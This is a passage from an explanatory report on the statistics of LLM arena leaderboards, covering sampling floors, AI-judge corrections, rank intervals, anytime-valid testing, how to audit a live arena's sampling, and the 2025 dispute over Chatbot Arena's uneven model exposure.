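With pair probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the terms in the second bracket are 5, 10 and 10. The two rare pairs therefore account for 80% of the variance of the gap between A and B, even though A and B meet directly in 8,000 of the 10,000 battles. The table shows what happens as B–C and C–A become rarer and the total stays at 10,000 votes.

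| Probability of each rare pair | Expected votes on each | Standard error of A–B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3,333 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 16.5 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 52 |

In the last row, A and B have met almost 10,000 times, but ten votes on each of the other pairs determine how precise the estimate is. (With so few votes the formula itself is only approximate.)

### Why exploration has to continue

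An operator might hope to start with a generous exploration floor and let it shrink to zero. Sargent and colleagues prove that this has a lasting cost. Normally the error of an estimate is proportional to 1/√T, so 100 times as many battles make it ten times as precise. If a pair's probability falls to zero, no regular estimator of its win rate can achieve that rate. (Regular means that the estimator behaves stably when the true win rate changes very slightly.)

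Suppose two evenly matched models are paired in battle t with probability 1/√t. The pair has about 200 votes after 10,000 battles and 2,000 after a million, so the standard error of the win rate falls from 3.5 to 1.1 percentage points. With 100 times as many battles, the estimate is only about three times as precise. If the probability is 1/t, the pair has about 10 votes after 10,000 battles and 14 after a million, and the standard error falls only from 16 to 13 points.

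Both estimates still approach the truth, but more slowly. The theorem also covers only a pair's own win rate, estimated without a ranking model. If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the operator can sample some pairs less and less often, as long as the comparison graph stays connected. The floor protects the estimates if the model is wrong.

### Lowering the floor with an AI judge

PP-Rank (prediction-powered ranking), the AI-judge correction of Sargent and colleagues, also makes a lower floor practical. Subtracting a multiple of the judge's prediction from each vote reduces the squared error in the formula for V, which offsets a larger 1/P. The judge's average prediction on the extra prompts adds some variance, but this variance shrinks as the operator adds prompts.

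To set the floor, the operator starts with the one it would use with human votes alone and calculates the worst-case variance, assuming every pair is shown as rarely as that floor allows. It then lowers the floor until the worst-case variance with the judge's help reaches the same level. If the judge removes 36% of the variance from human votes, the floor can fall to roughly 64% of its original value, so an operator that drew 10% of battles uniformly could draw about 6.4% instead. The operator repeats the calculation as votes come in and keeps a small fixed minimum in case the estimates are wrong.

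PP-Rank also estimates the best multiple from the data. If the judge is uninformative, the multiple approaches zero and the method falls back on human votes. In large samples, the judge therefore can't increase the total variance of the fitted scores.

In the ten-model test, with 30,000 extra prompts and most battles among the current top five, PP-Rank's average squared error was 36% lower and its intervals were 19% narrower than those of a weighted fit to the votes alone. It recovered the exact ranking in 36% of runs, compared with 29% for the weighted fit. In another experiment, 10,000 battles were enough to certify the best model in 38% of runs with uniform sampling and 52% with a rule that favoured models still in contention for first place. Adding PP-Rank to that rule raised the figure to 74%.

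The 53% cost reduction comes from a separate, fully synthetic test. It had four models, priced at $40, $3, $0.16 and $0.07 per million tokens, and a sampling rule that always chose the two cheapest except when exploring. A randomly drawn pair costs about 94 times as much as the cheapest pair, so nearly any cut in exploration saves money. The size of the cut depended on the judge:

| Correlation between the judge and the true preference | Cost reduction |
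|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

Precision stayed about the same in every row. But the top figure requires a judge that predicts the true win probability exactly for every prompt, and even a correlation of 0.71 saves only about a seventh of the cost.

The test also used ten extra prompts for every vote but counted only the cost of the battles. Generating answers from all four models to those prompts would cost about ten times as much as the most expensive battle, assuming answers of equal length. The saving is therefore realistic only for an operator that already has the answers. Sargent and colleagues leave for future work the study of changing preferences and of judges trained on the incoming votes.

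### From score gaps to possible ranks

A model's rank depends on its gaps to all the other models, so a set of possible ranks is reliable only if all the relevant intervals are right at once. PP-Rank calculates joint intervals for every gap and uses them to bound each model's rank. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are certainly better, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number that are certainly worse.

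Covering the score gaps between all pairs of models at once requires wider intervals. With 50 equally well-measured models, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 for one gap to about 4.0 for all 1,225. LMSYS's 2024 joint method uses a chi-square limit that covers every combination of scores, which raises the multiplier to about 8.1. LMSYS showed intervals with and without this correction because the corrected ones are very conservative.

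Arena's ranks can be very uncertain even without a full correction. In the October 2026 mathematics snapshot that Sargent and colleagues cite, the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29, so a reader had little basis for choosing it over the model in tenth place. If the models are evenly spaced, cutting the top model's possible rivals from 28 to 14 would take about four times as many votes. Intervals 19% narrower, as in the PP-Rank test, would still leave about 23 possible rivals.

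A joint guarantee would probably widen the range. If Arena separates two models only when their individual 95% intervals don't overlap, it requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. That is more than is needed for a single comparison, but less than the 4.0 needed for a joint guarantee across 50 models.

LMArena used to publish only the best possible rank of each model. This favoured new models, because their wide intervals overlap with those of more models above them. The rank spread corrects this by also showing the worst possible rank.

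### Stopping when the result looks good

All of these intervals assume that the operator chose the time of the analysis in advance. On a leaderboard, anyone can look at the results after every update, and an operator may stop collecting votes or announce a winner when the result looks clear. Each look is another chance for a false result. If two models are equal, a test at the 5% level declares a winner about 14% of the time over five evenly spaced looks and 19% over ten. Requiring at least 1,000 votes before listing a model prevents only the earliest looks.

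In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 test questions. With one planned look at the data, standard 95% rank sets produced a false claim in under 4% of runs. With 200 looks, they produced one in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. Khosravi and Huo's own method produced one in 1.6% of runs.

Their method is anytime-valid: its error guarantee holds however often the operator checks the results and whenever it stops. It uses an e-process, which resembles a gambler's wealth. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets 20% of their money on A in every A–B battle. Each win for A multiplies the money by 1.2, and each loss multiplies it by 0.8. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence at the 5% level that A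 is better, no matter when the operator checks. If A wins 60% of battles, this typically takes about 150 votes.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to arena battles. Its method, SERPANT, runs such a test for each pair and limits the chance of ever making a false claim about any of them. It chooses the next battles through a tournament based on earlier results, and it can look for the top k models instead of the full order. According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT divides the permitted error equally among all ordered pairs. With 50 models there are 2,450 ordered pairs, so the gambler would need $49,000 instead of $20. Because the money grows exponentially, reaching that amount takes about 540 votes instead of 150.

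A betting test remains valid under adaptive sampling because the gambler bets on a pair only when it appears. The operator doesn't need to know each pair's sampling probability or keep it above a minimum, as long as it chooses pairs without using the prompt or the upcoming vote. If a pair rarely appears, its comparison stays undecided.

Khosravi and Huo's method requires every model to answer the same questions, so it can't handle battles. It starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties, and rules one out once the average wealth of the bets against it reaches $20. It reports only what is true in all the remaining orderings. Eight models have 545,835 possible orderings, so for larger pools the method uses a shortcut or integer programming. An operator can also stop testing a model once its place is clear. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, deciding whether each of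 395 models belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation.

### What it costs to look at any time

In one simulation, Khosravi and Huo's anytime-valid method certified on average 12.8 of 13 true differences after 2,000 questions, compared with 13.0 for a standard method that analyzed the data only once. On real benchmarks, standard methods led by up to 8 percentage points after a quarter of the questions. By the halfway point, the anytime-valid method matched or beat the strongest standard method on five of six benchmarks. These figures measure certified differences, so they don't show how much wider an arena's confidence intervals would be with the anytime-valid method.

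A standard formula for anytime-valid intervals gives a rough idea. For n votes and an error rate of α, the multiplier on the standard error is

√( (1 + ρ/n) · ln( (n + ρ) / (ρ · α²) ) )

where the operator sets ρ in advance to make the interval narrowest around a chosen number of votes. At that number, the multipliers are:

| What the intervals cover | One planned look | Any number of looks |
|---|---|---|
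| One pair | 1.96 | 3.0 |
| All 1,225 pairs of 50 models, with the error divided equally | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Being able to look at the results at any time makes the interval for one pair about 55% wider, and narrowing it back to its original width takes 2.4 times as many votes. For all the pairs together, it makes the intervals only about 20% wider, because the correction for many comparisons has already widened them.

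The loss of indirect evidence may be a bigger problem for an arena. If 50 equal models share 213,576 votes evenly and each test uses only its own pair's votes, the anytime-valid interval for a gap is about ±130 points. A Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes gives about ±21 points for one planned look at all the gaps. SERPANT's tournament can partly make up for this loss by concentrating votes on the pairs that matter most, but it can't do so for every pair at once.

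Anytime validity also doesn't protect against a changing mix of prompts. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use simulations to show that methods built for independent items from one fixed population can certify false differences when models are better at different items or when results from the same conversation are related. Their remedy applies to repeated runs of a fixed benchmark, so an arena can't use it directly.

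Arena votes can have both problems. In the earlier example of a launch that attracted programmers, the new model won 54% of that month's battles against a rival that was equally good on an even mix of prompts. A gambler with a well-chosen stake would reach $20 after about 940 votes from that month, and the operator would certify a lead that doesn't exist on the even mix. To prevent this, the operator can run a separate test for each type of prompt or fix the mix of prompts before testing.

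## Checking how a live arena samples

Outsiders can use an arena's released votes to count how often each pair of models met, even though they can't see the probabilities the arena used to choose pairs. They can use those counts to check whether the arena follows its stated sampling policy and whether unequal sampling changed the scores.

### Step 1: obtain the votes

The auditor needs the two models, the result and the time of every battle. One convenient source is LMArena's release of about 140,000 battles from 17 April to 25 July 2025. The auditor has to load the times separately, because LMArena's short example for Arena-Rank leaves them out.

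The operator's promises about data have changed. In May 2024, LMSYS (2024) promised to share 20% of the votes periodically. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. By September, LMArena (2025) promised only "a fraction of the data", and Arena kept that wording in April 2026. The company still claims in both later versions that anyone can audit the leaderboard with public data.

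An arena's released votes can be used to estimate how often it showed each model only if they are a random sample of its battles. An auditor can check this by dividing each model's released votes by the growth in its published vote count over the same period. If the result is 20% for one model and 5% for another, the release is a poor guide to how often the site showed them.

Public data can also leave out whole classes of battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no battles with unreleased models in the public data. Suppose a site runs 10,000 battles, of which 8,000 include an unreleased model, and publishes only the other 2,000. If a public model takes part in 800 of the unpublished battles and 100 of the published ones, it appears in 9% of all battles but only 5% of the published ones.

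An auditor can avoid this problem by collecting battles directly. Singh and colleagues ran a script that collected about 150 a day. In each battle, the script asked the models who they were and then voted for a tie. The site discards the vote because of that question. The method captures unreleased models, but it is slow because measuring a 5% share to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,800 battles.

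### Step 2: count pairs by day

The auditor builds a separate count matrix for each day, because a total over several months mixes different pools of models.

The July 2025 release averages 1,400 battles a day. With 50 models in the pool, that is about one battle per pair per day, so the auditor has to combine several weeks of data before judging a pair. It is a warning sign if two models never meet although both are getting plenty of other battles, or if a model's battle count jumps suddenly without a matching release or announcement.

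Two models with no battles in a partial release may still have met in the arena. If they met ten times and the operator released a random 20% of battles, there is an 11% chance that the release includes none of theirs.

### Step 3: compute each model's share

A model's share is the fraction of a day's battles that include it. The shares add up to 200% because every battle has two models. With 50 models and uniform sampling, each model's expected share is 4%. On a day with 1,400 battles, a model should appear in 42 to 70 of them about 95% of the time.

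An auditor should compare each model's share of battles before adding shares up by provider, because under uniform sampling a provider with ten models gets ten times as many battles as a provider with one. Averages over several weeks are also safer than peaks. If a provider's models each have a true share of 10%, and the auditor checks 100 daily shares based on 150 battles each, the highest will typically be about 17% by chance alone.

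Readers can't tell from the released votes how often the site drew a model if some users left without voting. A model may have a low share of the votes because the site rarely showed it, or because its battles were too dull for users to vote on.

### Step 4: find the weak links

The auditor next checks whether the comparison graph is connected, and then whether any large group of models is linked to the rest by only a few votes. If the second-smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix is close to zero, the graph has a weak link, and the signs of the corresponding eigenvector's entries show which models lie on each side.

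Suppose an arena has two groups of 25 models, with only 100 battles between the groups, all evenly matched. The estimated rating gap between any model in one group and any model in the other then has a standard error of at least 35 points, no matter how many battles take place within each group. This problem would typically arise between retired models and recent ones.

Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven models with scores from 1000 to 1450. When every pair could meet, the fitted scores ranked the models correctly. When only some pairs could meet, the fitted scores misplaced the four weakest models. Singh and colleagues warn that removing models could break up Chatbot Arena's comparison graph, but they don't show that this had happened.

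Partial data make the danger look greater than it is. A release of 20% of the data would contain about 20 of the 100 linking battles, raising the standard error to 78 points. A release that covers three months also omits any links formed earlier.

### Step 5: compare the shares with the policy

The auditor turns each rule in the policy into a prediction. Under LMArena's policy of September 2025, a public model's share should rise with its score and with the width of its confidence interval. The auditor can regress daily shares on the previous day's score and interval width, then add the provider's name as a predictor. If the name still helps to predict the share, something outside the stated rule is affecting the sampling.

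Under the April 2026 policy, all models except new and leading ones should have nearly equal shares. Arena's later wording is so general that almost any pattern would fit it. The rule that at least 20% of battles include only public models is precise, but readers can't check it from the released votes if those leave out battles with non-public models.

Retirements are easier to check because Arena points readers to a public record of them on GitHub. If a model gets almost no battles but isn't in the record, Arena has in effect retired it without an announcement.

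### Step 6: refit with and without weights

Before comparing fits, the auditor should try to reproduce the published scores. Small mismatches may have a harmless cause. In 2024, the user eduagarcia reported in *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook* that the two sources gave slightly different scores. A maintainer traced the difference to numerical error in the fit.

The auditor then fits the scores once with equal weights and once with each pair weighted by the inverse of its frequency. If the gap between two models' scores differs between the fits by much more than chance allows, the auditor counts it as a fault. If 50 equally strong models share 140,000 votes and the weights cut the effective sample size to 64%, chance alone moves a gap by about 5 points. With this release, the auditor would therefore miss most distortions smaller than 10 points.

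The auditor has only the observed frequencies, not the logged probabilities. Neither fit can recover the result for a pair of models that were never compared, so agreement between the two fits doesn't prove that the scores are right.

### Step 7: list the ranks that change

The list should give each model's rank in both fits, its rank spread and its share of battles. Neighbouring models will often swap places by chance, so a move from fourth to sixth is no reason for concern if the model's rank spread runs from second to ninth.

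If the most frequently shown models fall in the ranking when the auditor adds weights, and the rarely shown ones rise, the sampling rule probably affected the ranking. The auditor can resample the votes 1,000 times and count how often each change reappears. The result applies to the period the released votes cover and may not hold for the current leaderboard.

### What the critics of Chatbot Arena measured

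The dispute over Chatbot Arena in spring 2025 shows how much an audit can establish without full logs. It began with a complaint from Cohere, a competitor that employed several of the critics. In late 2024, Cohere noticed that its Aya Expanse model seemed to get fewer battles than proprietary models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on 2 million battles and covers 42 providers, but it calculates its sampling rates from only the 5,864 battles that the script collected between January and March 2025. For each provider, it reports the highest share of a day's collected battles that any one model reached, counting only days with at least 100. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the counts.

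| Provider | Model | Battles that day | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (unreleased) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% | 27–42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% | 25–44% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (unreleased) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% | 15–31% |
| Meta | gaia (unreleased) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% | 13–25% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 of 179 | 16.2% | 12–22% |
| Cohere | grapefruit-polar-bear (unreleased) | 18 of 165 | 10.9% | 7–17% |
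| Allen AI | Tülu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% | 2–7% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (unreleased) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% | 1–8% |

A tenfold difference is too large to be chance, even between peak sampling rates. But a peak is a poor guide to a provider's average rate, and providers that tested many models had more chances to reach a high one. GPT-4.5 reached its peak one day after the date in its name, when a site that gives new models extra traffic would be expected to show it often.

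Singh and colleagues also counted 205 of the 243 public models as silently retired, because they averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The operator's code listed only 47 as retired, and the two groups must overlap, since together they exceed 243. By Singh and colleagues' count, 80% of proprietary models were inactive, compared with 88% of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and 89% of fully open-source ones.

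### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for users. The largest labs often have several of the best models, so they would get many battles even without favouritism. LMArena added that its policy explained how it sampled models and that it had published each provider's historical share of battles.

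The reply is stronger when combined with the statistical case for giving new and leading models more battles, and with LMArena's later claim that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased. On this view, uneven sampling gives volunteers better answers and readers faster results, and reweighting removes the bias it would otherwise cause.

Some versions of the policy disclosed more about the sampling rule than others. In the version last updated in May 2024, LMSYS promised to make the selection of models public but gave no sampling rule. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a December 2024 version as promising a consistent sampling rate across models, and elsewhere describes it as giving new models more weight. So at least the preference for new models seems to have been public before the dispute.

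### The published rule and the deployed one

In its 2024 paper, LMSYS proposed choosing pairs of models by how much one more vote would narrow their confidence intervals. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the live site used this rule and urged the operator to adopt it.

The published rule also favours new models, so the high peaks don't prove the point. Suppose 50 established models have 174 votes per pair, and a new model has ten votes against each of them. If every pair has the same variance, the rule would put the new model in about 75% of battles.

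LMArena's own account is better evidence. The published rule depends on vote counts and variances and doesn't favor models with high scores. Under it, a leading model with thousands of votes would get fewer battles, yet LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often. The 2024 FastChat code also drew models using weights set by the operator, without using earlier votes. The live site therefore didn't use the published rule, at least not by itself. LMArena didn't address this criticism in its reply.

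### Which weights the disputed scores used

Arena announced its reweighting in July 2025, almost three months after the dispute began, so the reweighting alone can't justify the earlier scores. The 2024 paper had already proposed inverse weights, but the public code suggests an unweighted fit. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces the official notebook's function, which applies no weights unless someone supplies them. When eduagarcia ran the official ranking script with its default settings, the scores matched the notebook's exactly. The maintainer confirmed that the leaderboard used the same data and settings as the script. The leaderboard therefore very probably weighted every vote equally in its scores of 29 March 2024.

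There is less evidence for the next 16 months. Arena called the July 2025 scheme "improved", which hints at some earlier form of weighting, but didn't describe one. LMArena didn't mention weights in its reply to the critics. The policy included the argument that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased by September 2025, but it is unproven whether that argument applied to the disputed scores.

### Was exposure unequal?

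Both sides agree that the sampling was uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, they repeated the sampling findings and put the proprietary models' share at 61.4%.

The dispute over open models is mostly about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% because it left out open-weight models such as Llama, and gave 40.9% for all open models. The critics' two groups add up to 38.6%, which is close. But LMArena also described a figure of nearly 41% as the share of battles that involve an open model. With random pairing, open models would then have supplied only about 23% of the answers, so the comparison depends on whether LMArena meant a share of battles or a share of answers.

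It is harder to tell whether the site favoured particular companies. Unreleased models offer the fairest comparison, because all of them were new. On 31 January 2025, two from Google appeared in 52 and 36 of the 152 collected battles. Cohere's four never appeared in more than 11% of the battles on a qualifying day. But on 11 March, three Cohere variants appeared in 11, 14 and 16 of 150 battles, and a Meta variant appeared in 14. The differences may reflect early scores, the number of models in testing that day or a deliberate preference, and the collected battles aren't enough to tell which.

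### Did it bias the scores or only widen the intervals?

Extra battles alone don't raise a Bradley-Terry score, since they bring losses as well as wins. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, suggested that a model has more chance to rise the longer it stays in the arena. That could happen if prompts shift in its favour.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of shifting prompts in a simulation with four models and two types of task. When they retired one model halfway through the 2,000 battles, the order of the models changed. But the simulated preferences were extreme, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first task and only 20% on the second. The simulation shows that retirements can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much they distorted Chatbot Arena's.

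Refitting the real votes with and without weights would be more informative, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't include this comparison. Later work by Bakshi and colleagues suggests that departures from the Bradley-Terry model are usually small, so pair selection alone seems unlikely to cause a large bias, although changing prompts could add to the bias.

The effect on precision is more certain. With 100,000 votes, a model with a 3.4% share gets 3,400 battles, enough for an interval of about ±12 points against evenly matched, well-measured opponents. A model with a 34% share gets about ±4 points. These peak shares didn't last, so the real differences in precision were probably smaller.

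### Did extra battles give providers more data?

A company that serves its own model receives every prompt sent to it. Singh and colleagues note that developers whose models ran on someone else's servers often had to rely on public data or request 20% of the data from their own battles. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one unreleased variant to 19.4% with three.

The value of the extra prompts is less clear. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data came from the arena. On ArenaHard, where an AI judge compares models' answers to 500 arena prompts, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B. Their scores on MMLU, the exam benchmark, didn't improve. Also, 7.3% of the arena's prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

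LMArena reasonably objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the result doesn't show a gain on the live leaderboard. The experiment also compares having arena data with having none, while most of the dispute is about having more or less of it.

### What full logs would settle

Auditors could also use the logs that an operator needs for inverse weighting, especially if the logs recorded any weights set by hand. Auditors would then know each model's exact exposure instead of relying on peak sampling rates estimated from a few thousand collected battles. They could compare models of the same age, score and interval width to see whether the provider still affected how often a model was sampled.

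If the operator released the votes along with the logged probabilities, anyone could refit the scores, measure the bias in each score gap and calculate how much the unequal sampling reduced precision. The operator would also have to release the old fitting code and settings to show which weights it used before July 2025. A count of the prompts sent to each provider would show which providers received more data, but only their training records could show what they did with it.
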